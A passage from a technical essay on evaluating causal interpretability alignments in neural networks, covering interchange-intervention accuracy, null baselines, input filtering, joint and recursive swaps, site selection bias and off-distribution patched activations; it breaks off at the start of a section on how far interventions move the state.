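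With nine tokens, doing nothing and copying everything would each produce the target less than 0.3% of the time. On these pairs, separate subspaces for each position scored 1.00 for networks with 1,024 hidden units, 0.18 for those with 256, and 0.00 for those with 64. Short sequences are a much less demanding test, and with only one token, one of the two trivial interventions always works.

Csordás and colleagues then tested whether the smaller networks store pairs of neighboring tokens. Each token inside a sequence belongs to two such pairs, so changing one token means swapping two variables. Under the same design, a pair would have stayed unchanged only if neither of its tokens was selected, which has a probability of 1/4. Swapping three quarters of the variables on average would have been close to copying the whole state. They therefore changed one token at a time and required the source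 to match the base on the tokens next to it.

Networks with 256 units scored 0.97 in this second test, up from 0.18. The choice of variables may not explain the whole rise, because the second test also changes fewer tokens at once. Testing both hypotheses with single-token changes would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of input pairs.

### Keeping the answer out of the source

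A test is also too easy if the source already contains the complete target. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) studies a recurrent network that repeats English words as sequences of phonemes (speech sounds). One edit changes the vowel in "plant" to the vowel in "crisp", so the network should say "plint". If the source were "plint", copying the whole state would produce the right output, and a learned subspace could copy the surrounding sounds along with the vowel.

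The study's sources match the target only at the positions that the swapped variables cover, with random phonemes elsewhere. In the example, the source for a test of single positions is "crisp". When each subspace covers two neighboring positions, the sounds on both sides of the vowel must also match, so the source is "flinch". The study compared subspace swaps with methods that add a vector computed only from the position and the old and new phonemes. Random context in the source prevents the subspace method from using information that the other methods don't get.

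With these sources, single-position subspaces produced the right output for 0% of edits meant to turn a real word into a made-up one, 10% of edits meant to do the reverse, and 57% of edits where base and target were both real words. Momeni and colleagues had checked that the network repeats every base and target correctly without an intervention, so the low scores aren't simply due to words it can't say.

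The choice of targets also affects the score. Accuracy for the best vector-adding method rose from 72% to 87% after excluding made-up words with three-phoneme sequences that never occur in the training words. The null score is 0 with or without this exclusion, because every edit changes the word. So two sets of pairs can have the same null score but differ a lot in difficulty.

### Swaps that should change nothing

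Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, instead avoids output-changing pairs. For each base, the evaluator draws a source on which the hypothesized variable has the same value. If the hypothesis is right, the source's activations should work as well as the base's own. The evaluator therefore uses the high-level model only to select the swaps and doesn't need to intervene on it. The evaluator then compares the network's average performance, usually its loss, before and after the replacements.

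The rule also preserves how often each value of V occurs. V is 0 for three quarters of the three-bit inputs. The base and source have the same V in 40 of the 64 ordered pairs, and V is 0 in 36 of those 40. Drawing uniformly from the 40 pairs would therefore raise the share of bases with V = 0 to nine tenths. Drawing the base first, and then a source with the same V, keeps it at three quarters. Copying h1 gives the right output 95% of the time when pairs are drawn uniformly from the 40, and 95.8% when the base is drawn first.

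Neither figure shows that h1 carries V, since leaving the activations unchanged would also score 100%. The full method makes the test harder by also replacing the activations that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activations from unrelated inputs. Under the hypothesis that h1 carries V by itself, h2 is irrelevant to the rest of the computation, so the evaluator can draw it at random. The network now makes errors when c_b = 0. It outputs 0 instead of 1 in 1/16 of cases because h2 is off when V should be on, and 1 instead of 0 in another 1/16 because h1 and h2 happen to be on together. Accuracy falls from 100% to 87.5%.

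The average output, however, stays at 5/8, because the two kinds of error cancel. The evaluator therefore has to compare a measure such as the loss, which counts both kinds of error. Causal scrubbing also accepts any hypothesis that every detail of the input matters everywhere. Such a hypothesis explains nothing, but it passes because it rules out every replacement that would change anything. Swaps that change the output avoid this problem, but they require a high-level model that predicts the new answer.

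### Whether designed pairs help in training

Methods such as DAS need pairs for training as well as for scoring, and designing them takes work. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* tests whether this work improves the learned subspace, again using the answer-position variable at layer 17 of Gemma-2 2B. One comparison keeps the same bases, sources and number of training updates, and only shuffles which source goes with which base:

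| Training pairs | Target taken from the network's own answer probabilities | Target taken from the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Designed by the benchmark | 89.94% | 91.40% |
| Same inputs, shuffled | 89.87% | 90.06% |

The designed pairing raised the score by 0.07 points with one kind of target and 1.34 with the other. Each test pair counts for 0.8 points, so even the larger difference is fewer than two pairs. The variety of sources mattered more. Replacing the benchmark's separate source prompts with the 108 base prompts lowered the score from 89.87% to 84.24%. Random pairing can use all 383 prompts that the model answers correctly, which raised the score to 90.84%. When training data and updates were matched more closely, DAS with designed pairs scored 91.70%, and the method with random pairs scored between 89.03% and 92.00%, depending on the loss function.

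This is good evidence that designed pairs add little to training for this variable. One likely reason is that random pairs already work well in this task. Correct answers are spread evenly over four options, so two random questions have different answer positions three quarters of the time, and their letters vary too. In the three-bit task, only 3/16 of random pairs are output-changing, so an evaluator could need to train on many more random pairs.

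The benchmark's designed pairs produced all of these scores, so the comparison doesn't show that random pairs are good enough for scoring. Another experiment in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* suggests that the scoring pairs matter much more. It trained subspaces on random pairs of ordinary science questions, where the second option is normally labelled B, so the letter and position variables change together. On held-out pairs of the same kind, the patched model gave the source's answer 94.8% of the time. On MIB's designed pairs for these questions, the same subspaces scored 70.0%.

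Part of that gap could have other causes. The first figure measures agreement with the model's own answer on the source, right or wrong, while MIB requires the correct answer and drops inputs the model gets wrong. But a subspace that carried the letter as well as the position would do well on the ordinary questions and fail when the letters change independently. Subspaces trained on the correct answers instead of the model's own scored lower on the ordinary questions (92.4%) and slightly higher on MIB's pairs (71.5%). The second difference is about as large as the variation between training runs.

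## Filtering the inputs and splitting the score by subgroup

Evaluators rarely score every possible pair. They often drop inputs, usually those the network gets wrong, and average over the rest. Suppose an alignment scores 1.00 on 90% of the pairs and 0.40 on the other 10%. The IIA is then 0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.94. With the same network and alignment, an even mix of the two groups gives 0.70, and dropping the weaker group gives 1.00.

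If the evaluator reports a score for each group, readers can reweight the scores to fit their own mix:

IIA = Σ w_g × IIA_g,

where w_g is the share of pairs in group g. A reader who expects 30% of pairs to come from the weaker group would get 0.82.

These have to be groups of pairs, and scoring each group of inputs separately leaves some pairs out. If a share q of the inputs belongs to group A and the rest to group B, then

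IIA = q² × AA + q(1 − q) × (AB + BA) + (1 − q)² × BB,

where AB is the score for bases from A with sources from B, and the other terms follow the same pattern. Take an alignment that scores 1.00 within each group and 0.20 across them. With groups of equal size, the IIA is 0.60. But an evaluator who tests A and B separately will report 1.00 twice and never run the swaps that fail. Filtering inputs also removes more pairs than it may seem to, since dropping 10% of the inputs removes 19% of the pairs.

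### Dropping the inputs that the network gets wrong

The usual argument for a correctness filter is that most high-level models always give the right answer. So if the network gets the base input wrong without any intervention, a failed swap may be due to that error rather than the alignment.

But the errors can also be evidence about the algorithm. For the invented adder, a correctness filter removes exactly the sums whose ones digits add up to 10, and raises the IIA from 0.91 to 1.00. The activation does represent the carry on the sums that the adder gets right, but the filter has removed the only evidence that the adder actually computes whether the ones digits add up to more than 10. A high-level model with that variable instead of the carry would also predict the adder's wrong answers, and would score 1.00 without any filter.

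A 2023 experiment on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, measured how much correctness matters in practice. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, gave Alpaca a price and asked it to answer yes only if the price was between two bounds. It was right 85% of the time. Their boundary hypothesis has two variables, one for whether the price is above the lower bound and one for whether it is below the upper bound. The answer is yes if both are true. They searched for these variables with Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap. They then tested the hypothesis on ordinary inputs, on inputs that Alpaca gets right, and on 1,000 inputs that it gets wrong:

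| Inputs | Task accuracy | Highest IIA at any token and layer | Correlation with the main results across tokens and layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Correct only | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Incorrect only | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The filter raised the score by only two points because the swaps often succeed even on inputs that Alpaca gets wrong. Wu and colleagues point out that the score on these inputs, 0.71, is far above the task accuracy of zero, and that the scores follow a similar pattern across tokens and layers. They infer that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these inputs and may only narrowly miss the right answer.

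A patch that does nothing can still score above zero, so zero is the wrong baseline for the 0.71. Task accuracy compares Alpaca's answer with the correct answer to the base, while IIA compares it with the answer expected after the swap. Suppose the base has bounds of $2.50 and $7.50 and a price of $8.00, and Alpaca wrongly says yes. If the source's price is below its own upper bound, the swap should change the correct answer from no to yes. Alpaca already says yes, so a patch that does nothing counts as a success.

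With only two possible answers, the null score (the score for doing nothing) on inputs the network gets wrong is p, the share of output-changing pairs, instead of the usual 1 − p. Wu and colleagues found that a random rotation scores about 0.50 on ordinary inputs, which would fit a p of about one half, but they give no such baseline for inputs the network gets wrong. If p is one half there too, the gain over doing nothing is 0.21 on those inputs and 0.38 on inputs the network gets right.

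A swap can also repair an error. If Alpaca has incorrectly computed whether the price is below the upper bound, the swap can copy in a correct value from the source. Alpaca would then still be combining the two variables in the usual way, but its error would have come from computing one of them rather than from a near miss at the output. The correlation of 0.84 is better evidence for a shared mechanism than the 0.71, since the null score is the same at every site and can't create a pattern across sites. But the correlation could partly reflect which sites affect the answer at all. For the wrong inputs, reporting scores separately for output-changing and unchanged pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

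### Requiring the label to change

An evaluator can also filter pairs by whether the swap should change the network's output. In their 2021 study of BERT, Geiger and colleagues kept only inputs that the network labels correctly. When they computed success rates for individual locations in the network, they also counted only swaps that should change the label. This second filter makes the null score zero, but it leaves out the pairs that test for side effects.

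For their largest sets of mutually interchangeable inputs, they required only one output-changing pair. The three-bit network shows why even this helps. With V wrongly aligned with h1, the swap succeeds in both directions for 21 of the 28 pairs of different inputs. The two largest interchangeable sets have five inputs each:

| Set | Value of V | Does h1 equal V? | Output-changing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
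| The four inputs with b = 1, and (0,0,1) | 0 or 1 | Always | Yes |
| The four inputs with b = 0, and (0,1,1) | Always 0 | Not on (1,0,0) or (1,0,1) | None |

With b = 0, the alignment passes every swap only because no swap should change the output. Requiring at least one pair whose swap should change the output rules this set out. The set with b = 1 is more informative. V equals a on these inputs, so h1 holds the value of V and the alignment is correct there, although it is wrong in general.

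One output-changing pair is still very little evidence about a set of several hundred inputs. The share of output-changing pairs in the set would be more useful.

### Finding where an alignment works

The size of the largest interchangeable set measures how far an alignment works, but it doesn't show what the inputs in the set have in common. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of graph to find this out in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. Each input is a node, and an edge connects two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions for every variable in the high-level model. They call such a pair interchange-consistent. A set is interchange-consistent if every pair in it is connected.

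Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a task that the network does well, and keep only the inputs that it gets right.
2. Find a candidate alignment, for example with DAS or whole-state patching.
3. Build the graph and search it for large sets, or "buckets", in which at least 98% of pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

Finding the largest set exactly is too slow for large graphs, so the search in step 3 is approximate. It starts from each of the ten inputs with the most connections and keeps adding the input that leaves the set most densely connected. It stops when any addition would bring the density below 98%. The largest set found becomes a bucket, and the search can continue on the remaining inputs. Inputs in no such set form a bucket of their own.

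The graph's density is a stricter measure than IIA because it counts a pair of inputs only if the interchange succeeds in both directions. If the density is D, the IIA over pairs of different inputs for a single variable can be anywhere from D to (1 + D)/2. A density of 24% therefore allows an IIA of up to 0.62.

A high score inside a bucket does not by itself show that the bucket reflects a real difference between inputs, because the search selects inputs whose swaps succeed. The minimum bucket size is two, so a single connected pair would qualify. The difference is real if the classifier can predict from an input's features whether new swaps will work. Li and colleagues train classifiers on hand-labeled features and on features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a hidden state into many features, only a few of them active at once.

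### A missing variable

One of their tasks has the same form as the three-bit example, with (a AND b) OR c as the correct output, but a, b and c are comparisons between the six input tokens, such as whether the second and fourth are equal. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to 99.7% accuracy on this task, and deliberately started with a high-level model whose only variable was the output. DAS found a site well before the final token where swapping this variable had an IIA of about 0.78.

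The graph splits into two buckets, V = 0 and V = 1. When V is 0, the output equals c, so a site that carries only c will pass every swap. Such a site fails only if the source has c = 0 and V differs between base and source. This happens in 12 of the 64 base-source pairs in the three-bit case, which would give an IIA of 0.81, close to the observed 0.78.

The split therefore identifies V as the missing variable. After adding V to the high-level model, the researchers found a site where it aligns almost perfectly and an earlier site where it aligns only partly. When they applied the procedure to the earlier site, the resulting buckets differed in a. They conclude that GPT-2 computes a AND b and then combines the result with c, rather than computing the equivalent (a OR c) AND (b OR c). V's nearly perfect alignment is probably the best evidence for this, since the other algorithm has no such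 intermediate variable.

Every input in the bucket with V = 1 has an output of 1, so swaps within the bucket should never change the output. An intervention that did nothing would also score high there, so the high score is not evidence that the site carries the output.

### Positions and languages

The second experiment uses prompts with ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question like "Who filled a cup?". The hypothesis is that Gemma-2 2B first finds the position of the relevant statement and then looks up the name there. If the base question is about the third statement and the source question is about the ninth, a successful swap makes the model answer with the name in the base's ninth statement. Li and colleagues copied the full state at the last token in layer 15 and built a graph from 512 prompts. The graph's density was 24%.

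Most prompts in the large bucket ask about the first three statements or the last one, while most prompts outside it ask about the six in between. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found the same weakness in the middle by examining each position. The bucket is much too large to have arisen by chance. If the same number of connections were scattered at random among 512 inputs, the largest fully connected set would probably have only seven or eight members.

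On new prompts, a classifier that used only the position selected a group with an IIA of 90%, and one that used the autoencoder features selected a group with an IIA of 98%. If the questions are spread evenly over the four positions, an intervention with no effect would fail on the three quarters of pairs where the position differs, because the swap should change the answer there. But when questions are spread evenly over the whole task, the four positions cover only 40% of questions and 16% of random pairs, so both scores describe a small part of the task.

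In the third experiment, on the language spoken in a city, the researchers trained a version of DAS on Llama-3.1 8B to change the language without changing other attributes, such as the country or time zone. Its IIA on held-out inputs was only 14.3%. The graph had a density of about 10%, but it contained a bucket of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%.

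Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as English. The network had already answered all of these inputs correctly, so an intervention that does nothing would score 100% in a bucket with a single language. The 98% shows only that the patch rarely makes a correct answer wrong. Li and colleagues recognise that swaps between languages mostly fail, and they conclude that the subspace separates a few large clusters instead of representing language in general. Yet they describe the two buckets as regions where the representation is highly faithful. The 2021 rule that a set must contain a pair whose swap changes the output would have rejected a bucket with only one language, but their procedure has no equivalent.

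### Swapping between rare and common words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) chose their groups in advance and also tested swaps between them, to find out whether language models handle rare and common words differently. They used Pythia language models, whose training text is public, so they could count how often each token occurs in it. They divided the vocabulary into bands by frequency, with the most common tokens in each band about 3.5 times as frequent as the least common. After removing tokens with capital letters and matching the bands for word length, they had four bands of 703 tokens each for the main analysis. A control condition drew from all four bands in proportion to frequency.

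The task is to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. The model reads five random tokens, a target, ten distractors and then the same five tokens again, and should predict the target. All tokens in a sequence come from the same frequency band, so token frequency varies between sequences while the task stays the same.

The question arose from circuit discovery, which searches for a small set of connections in the network that can perform a task without the rest. The algorithm selected somewhat different connections for each band, as if rare and common words used different mechanisms. To test this, Makou and colleagues copied the full state at the last token from a source in one band to a base in another, and checked whether the model then predicted the source's target. These are the scores at the best layer for each model:

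| Model size (parameters) | Same band | Different bands |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.466 | 0.466 |
| 160 million | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| 410 million | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| 1 billion | 0.986 | 0.985 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.968 | 0.972 |

In models with at least 160 million parameters, the IIA was at least 0.94 for every combination of different bands. The smallest model scores lower because it often fails at the task: its accuracy is between 30% and 67%, depending on the band.

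The comparison between the columns is more informative than the high scores. If the model represented its answer differently for rare and common words, a state from another band should be less usable in later layers, and the score should fall when the source and base come from different bands. It falls by 0.001 at most. An ineffective patch is also unlikely to score well, because the base and source have different targets. Copying the state in the first three layers never produced the source's target.

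The result is less informative about how the model finds the answer. The best layer is late in every model (layer 21 of 24 in the largest). By then, the state at the last token may already contain the predicted word, so copying that state would transfer the answer regardless of how earlier layers had computed it. Two different mechanisms would both pass this test if they wrote their answers in the same format.

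Makou and colleagues have separate evidence about the earlier computation. Connections that the algorithm selected for only one band gave other bands between 81% and 97% of the improvement they gave their own. They also trained small networks to use two different mechanisms and, using the same method, correctly found that the connections specific to one didn't help the other. This control tested circuits, not interchange interventions, so it doesn't establish that the IIA comparison would have detected two mechanisms.

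### When a filter is legitimate

Filtering is legitimate if the claim covers only the inputs that remain. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) provides a formal basis for such limited claims. It defines a form of abstraction based on interchange interventions for cases where researchers can check only states that the network produces, or a subset of them. This definition is explicitly weaker than one that covers arbitrary states. Similarly, "h1 carries V when b is 1" is a true and testable statement about the three-bit network, but reporting the score of 1.00 without the condition on b would be misleading.

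Filters based on the input alone, such as a range of prices or a band of word frequencies, are the easiest to justify, because a reader can apply them to a new input without running the network. Filtering by correctness requires one ordinary run and a known right answer. Because this filter removes the inputs the network gets wrong, the resulting claim covers only successful behaviour and can't be used to predict or explain failures.

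Filters based on the outcome of the swaps need the most care. Dropping every pair that fails would give any alignment with at least one success a score of 1.00. A search for well-connected inputs has a similar but less obvious effect. The evaluator therefore has to turn the search result into a rule and test it on new inputs, as Li and colleagues do with their classifiers.

In each case, the evaluator should report how many inputs the filter removed and the unfiltered score. If c is the share of pairs that remain and F is the filtered score, the score on all pairs is between c × F and c × F + (1 − c). For example, a filter that keeps 85% of the inputs keeps about 72% of random pairs, so with a filtered score of 0.98, the score on all pairs could be as low as 0.71.

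A correctness filter can also make networks harder to compare, because it can leave each one with different inputs. In the 2021 study, BERT had a test accuracy of 88% and an LSTM had 46%. At those rates, about 78% of random pairs would pass the filter for BERT and 21% for the LSTM. The LSTM still had much smaller interchangeable sets, and the filter probably didn't cause this, since it removed more of the LSTM's failures than BERT's. When two networks have closer scores, the evaluator can compare them on the inputs both get right and report how many inputs that leaves.

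## Choosing which variables and sites to intervene on

The three-bit algorithm has one intermediate variable, and its network has only a few activations that could hold it. Most high-level models have several variables, and a language model has far more activations that could hold them. The evaluator must then decide which variables to swap, whether to swap them together, and where in the network to swap them.

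### One variable at a time or several together

In their theoretical paper, Geiger and colleagues define interchange interventions to include both single and joint swaps. The evaluator picks one or more non-overlapping sets of variables, takes each set's values from its own source, and puts them into the same base run.

A network can pass all swaps of one variable at a time and still fail when two variables are swapped together. Suppose an algorithm takes two bits, a and b, sets V1 = a and V2 = b, and outputs V1 XOR V2, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The network sets h1 = a and h2 = b and outputs h1 XOR h2, but it also reads a and b directly from the input and flips its output if h1 differs from a and h2 differs from b. Without an intervention, h1 and h2 always match the input, so the network gets every input right.

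If the evaluator swaps only h1, h2 still matches the input, and the network doesn't flip its answer. The same is true when the evaluator swaps only h2. All 16 pairs succeed for each variable, so the IIA is 1.

Suppose the base is (0,0), V1 comes from source (1,0), and V2 comes from source (0,1). The algorithm computes 1 XOR 1 = 0. In the network, h1 and h2 are both 1 and both differ from the base input, so the network flips the 0 to a 1. With independent, uniformly drawn sources, each activation differs from the base input half the time, and both differ a quarter of the time. The swap therefore fails for 16 of the 64 combinations of a base and two sources, so the joint IIA is 0.75.

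Mixing single and joint swaps gives a score between the scores for each kind alone. In the DAS paper, Geiger and colleagues built training examples for two-variable models by choosing at random between swapping both variables from two sources and swapping one variable from one source. If half the swaps were joint, the XOR network would score 0.875.

This problem also arises outside neural networks. In *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models*, Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf (2025) construct two causal models that behave identically without interventions and under every intervention on a single variable, but differ under a joint intervention that sets one variable to 0 and another to 1. They also prove that single-variable interventions and observational data together do determine the joint effect if each variable contributes separately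 to the outcome, these contributions add up, and some further conditions hold.

Additivity is easy to check in a network. If two locations contribute separately to an output score, then

score with both swaps = score with swap 1 + score with swap 2 − score with no swap.

A large deviation from this equation means that the locations interact. The evaluator needs the output scores to measure the deviation, because a list of which single swaps succeeded isn't enough to predict the joint result.

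Using the same source input for both variables is usually an easier test than using a different source for each. A single source can only supply combinations of values that occur together in some input. Also, if the swapped variables fully determine the output, the expected answer is always the source's own answer, which patching the whole state will often produce.

If neither location feeds into the other, a single swap is a joint swap with separate sources in which one source is the base, which leaves that variable unchanged. Success on every joint swap therefore guarantees success on every single swap. But a random sample of joint swaps will contain few single swaps, so it is better to report the two scores separately. The number of possible sets also grows quickly with the number of variables. Nine variables, like the nine positions in the sequences that Csordás and colleagues studied,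 give 511 sets to swap.

### Copying from a run that is already patched

A recursive interchange intervention patches in a value from a run where the evaluator has already made another swap. It tests whether one variable affects another in the way the algorithm describes. Geiger and colleagues treat path patching, which tests particular routes through a network, as an intervention of this kind.

Suppose we add a variable A = a to the three-bit algorithm, so that V = A AND b and the output is V OR c. We also change the network. When c is 0, it still computes g = h1 AND h2, but when c is 1, it ignores h1 and h2 and computes g directly from the input bits.

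Every swap of h1 alone or g alone succeeds. The network uses h1 except when c is 1, and then the output is 1 whatever g is. Swapping h1 and g together also succeeds, because the copied g replaces whatever the network computed from h1.

A recursive swap can reveal the fault:

1. Run the network on (0,1,1), but copy h1 from a run on (1,0,0).
2. Read g from this patched run.
3. Copy that g into a run on (0,0,0).

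The algorithm computes V = 1 AND 1 = 1 in the first step and outputs 1 in the last step. But c is 1 in the first step, so the network ignores the copied h1 and computes g = 0, and its final output is 0. Over all 512 combinations of three inputs, 32 fail, so the recursive IIA is about 0.94. The network already made this error when c was 1, but the error could affect the output only after the evaluator moved g to an input with c = 0.

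### Combining the scores of several variables

Suppose V1 has an IIA of 1.0 and V2 has an IIA of 0.6. The average is 0.8 if the two variables are weighted equally, but 0.96 if 90% of the swaps are of V1. A reader who sees only the 0.96 can't tell that one variable fails on 40% of its swaps. If the null score for V2 is also 0.6, the evaluator has no evidence that the location carries V2.

A stricter rule counts a pair only if the swap succeeds for every variable. This gives 0.6 in the example, whatever the weights. In general, with two variables, the strict score is at most the lower of the two IIAs and at least their sum minus 1. Two variables with an IIA of 0.8 each have the same average as before, but their strict score can be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8, depending on whether they fail on the same pairs. With many variables the strict score can fall quickly. Ten variables that each have an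 IIA of 0.95 give a strict score of about 0.60 if their failures are independent. (The interchange-consistent pairs of Li and colleagues must also succeed in both directions, which in the first example would leave between 20% and 60% of pairs of different inputs.)

The strict rule still doesn't replace joint swaps. The XOR network passes it on every pair because each of its variables succeeds when swapped alone. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* includes joint swaps in its definition of abstraction, with a separate source for each set of variables. In the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues use a narrower test that scores each variable separately. This prevents a high score on one variable from masking a low score on another, but high scores on all of them don't establish that the network combines the variables as the algorithm does.

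### Coarse and fine variables

The evaluator also has to choose how much detail a variable should contain. In the original three-bit network, copying h1 and h2 together transfers both a and b, and the network then computes the source's value of V from them. Aligning V with h1 and h2 together gives an IIA of 1 on all 64 pairs, the same as aligning it with g. So the evaluator can't tell from a perfect score whether a location holds V itself or only the information later layers use to compute it.

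Geiger and colleagues found a case of this in BERT. They fine-tuned the model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They used DAS to find a subspace for whether one word implies the other, and swapping its values gave an IIA of 1.00. They then kept that subspace fixed and searched inside it for the identity of one of the words, using half of its dimensions, which gave an IIA of 0.98. They concluded that the subspace stored both words, not just the relation between them.

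The same procedure gave a different result for the network that compares two pairs of objects. DAS found a subspace for whether the first two objects were equal, with an IIA of up to 0.99. Searching within that subspace for the first object's identity gave an IIA of only 0.50 or 0.51, about chance for two outputs. This is much better evidence that the network stores the relation itself, though it doesn't completely rule out that the subspace also contains the object's identity in a form DAS doesn't find.

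### Layer, token position and number of dimensions

A site has a layer and, in a language model, a token position. If the evaluator swaps a subspace, the number of dimensions is another setting. DAS learns the directions but not these settings, so Geiger and colleagues tried several. These are their scores for the high-level models with two variables:

| Network | Dimensions per variable | Earliest layer tested | Middle layer | Latest layer |
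|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object pairs, 16 activations (layers 1, 2, 3) | 1 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| | 2 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| | 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| BERT, 768 activations (layers 7, 9, 11) | 64 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| | 128 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| | 256 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The choice of layer affects the score much more than the number of dimensions does. In the object-pair network, the score drops by more than a third from layer 1 to layer 2, probably because the network has started to combine the two relations into its answer by then. An evaluator who tested only layer 2 could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't compute the relations.

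Using more dimensions usually raises the score here, but at layer 11 of BERT, going from 128 to 256 dimensions lowers it from 0.92 to 0.86. A subspace can be too small to capture the whole variable, or so large that the swap also copies other information. In the object-pair network, two subspaces of eight dimensions each fill all 16 dimensions, so swapping both replaces the entire base state at that layer. This is harmless for this task because the answer depends only on the two relations.

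The table also leaves out most possible sites in BERT. Geiger and colleagues searched only the state of the token that BERT uses for its final classification, since a rotation across all tokens would have been too large. Even if the score at that token is low, the variable could be represented at another one.

### Reporting the best of many sites

An evaluator who tests many sites and reports the highest score will overestimate that site's true IIA, because the score is highest partly through luck in sampling. Suppose 100 sites all have a true IIA of 0.50, and the evaluator tests each on 100 independent pairs. The standard error at each site is 0.05. If the errors at different sites are independent, the highest score will average about 0.625, which is 2.5 standard errors too high. With 1,000 pairs per site, it will still average about 0.54. Neighboring layers tend to succeed and fail on the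 same pairs, which reduces the bias in practice but doesn't eliminate it.

The remedy is to choose the site on one set of data and score only that site on another. In the example, the expected score on the second set is 0.50, whichever site was chosen. The second set has to contain new inputs, not just new pairings of the old ones, since an input that works unusually well at one site would otherwise raise that site's score in both sets. The evaluator also can't try another site after a disappointing score, because the second set would then be used for selection too.

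The same applies to choosing the number of dimensions or the best of several training runs. The scores in the table above are the best of three runs, measured on the training data, although Geiger and colleagues had also created test pairs. Scoring on the training data probably matters little for the object-pair network, which had 640,000 training pairs and only 16 or 32 activations to rotate. The BERT scores need more caution because a rotation of 768 activations has about 295,000 free parameters, and the researchers trained it on 24,000 examples for the two-variable model, so some of the fit could be specific to those examples.

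In MIB, Mueller and colleagues test every layer and a few hand-picked token positions. They keep the best token position at each layer and report both the best layer's score and the average over layers. The average doesn't depend on choosing a layer, but it still depends on choosing the best token position at each one. If four positions at a layer had the same true score and independent standard errors of 0.05, the best measured score would be about 0.05 too high on average, and averaging over layers wouldn't remove this bias. The average also includes layers before the network has computed the variable, where no method can find it. A method that scored 1 in half the layers and 1/3 in the rest would average only 0.67.

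The benchmark has separate training, validation, public test and private test sets, so an evaluator can learn the subspace on the training set, choose the layer, token and dimensions on the validation set, and keep the test sets for the final score. Any baseline, such as a random subspace, should go through the same selection, or it will look worse simply because the evaluator tried fewer versions of it.

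In a competition based on the benchmark, entrants had to submit a site along with a featurizer, a function that turns the hidden state into the features to be swapped (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). A better score could come from either one, so comparing featurizers alone requires testing them at the same sites.

In the theory of Geiger and colleagues, the evaluator chooses the sites and the weights of the variables, but the aligned parts of the network can't overlap. Separate searches for two variables at the same layer can break this rule by returning directions that aren't perpendicular. The second swap then partly overwrites the first, and the result depends on their order. DAS avoids this problem when it learns both subspaces as different coordinates of one rotation. If the best sites are in different layers, a swap at the later site can also erase part of the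 earlier swap's effect. An evaluator who has chosen the sites separately should therefore also run joint swaps at those sites, on inputs that weren't used to choose them.

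## Patched activations that the network never produces by itself

A swap takes one part of the state from the source and keeps the rest from the base. Each part comes from an ordinary run, but there may be no input that produces both. If there is none, the network continues from a state it would never reach by itself, and its output can depend on weights that have no effect on ordinary inputs.

Suppose a hidden state consists of two activations, h1 and h2, and is always (1,1) on inputs where the variable V is 1 and (−1,−1) on inputs where V is 0. Copying h1 from a source with state (−1,−1) into a base with state (1,1) gives (−1,1). Natural inputs produce each of these values separately but never together, so the pair is an off-distribution activation.

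Suppose a later unit computes u = ReLU(h2 − h1 − 1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. On both natural states, h2 − h1 is 0, so u is 0. On (−1,1), u is 1. Testing the network on ordinary inputs can't reveal how u affects the output, because u is always 0 on those inputs.

Such a unit can move IIA in either direction. Take one network that outputs 1 when h1 + 3u is positive and another that outputs 1 when h2 − 3u is positive. Both get every ordinary input right. If the evaluator aligns V with h1, the scores over all four ordered pairs are:

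| What the network reads on ordinary inputs | IIA if u has no effect | IIA with u |
|---|---|---|
| h1 (the alignment is right) | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| h2 (the alignment is wrong) | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The difference comes entirely from the pair with base (1,1) and source (−1,−1), where the high-level model predicts 0. In the network that reads h1, the swap alone would produce 0, but u pushes the output back to 1. In the network that reads h2, copying h1 alone would change nothing, but u pushes the output to 0, which happens to match the prediction. A right and a wrong alignment therefore get the same score.

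### When a swap can't create a new state

This problem doesn't arise within a layer of the three-bit network. Each of the eight combinations of h1, h2 and h3 occurs on some input, as does each of the four combinations of g and h3. Copying activations into a layer therefore always leaves that layer in a state that some input produces.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that every possible swap of coordinates is safe only if every combination of values that each occur in some natural state is itself a natural state. If copying any coordinates from one natural state into another always gives a natural state, we can build any such combination one coordinate at a time. We start from a natural state with the right first coordinate, copy in the right second coordinate from another natural state, then the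 third, and so on. Every step gives a natural state, so the finished combination is natural too.

If the natural states also form a convex set, meaning that every point between two of them is natural, they must fill a box with edges parallel to the axes. A disc of radius 1 around the origin fails because it contains (1,0) and (0,1), but copying the first coordinate of (1,0) into (0,1) gives (1,1), which lies outside the disc.

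For DAS, the coordinates in this argument are the ones after the rotation. An evaluator who swaps only one subspace needs a weaker condition, that every natural value of the subspace occurs with every natural value of the rest of the state. A language model is unlikely to meet even this condition. If a subspace carries a city's country and the rest of the state carries the city's language, copying Japan into the state for Paris pairs Japan with French, a combination that few texts would produce.

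Whole-state patching always puts a natural state at the patched site. But the states at the other tokens come from the base input, so the combination across tokens can be new.

### How far common interventions move the state

Grant and colleagues measured the effect in language models for three kinds of intervention:

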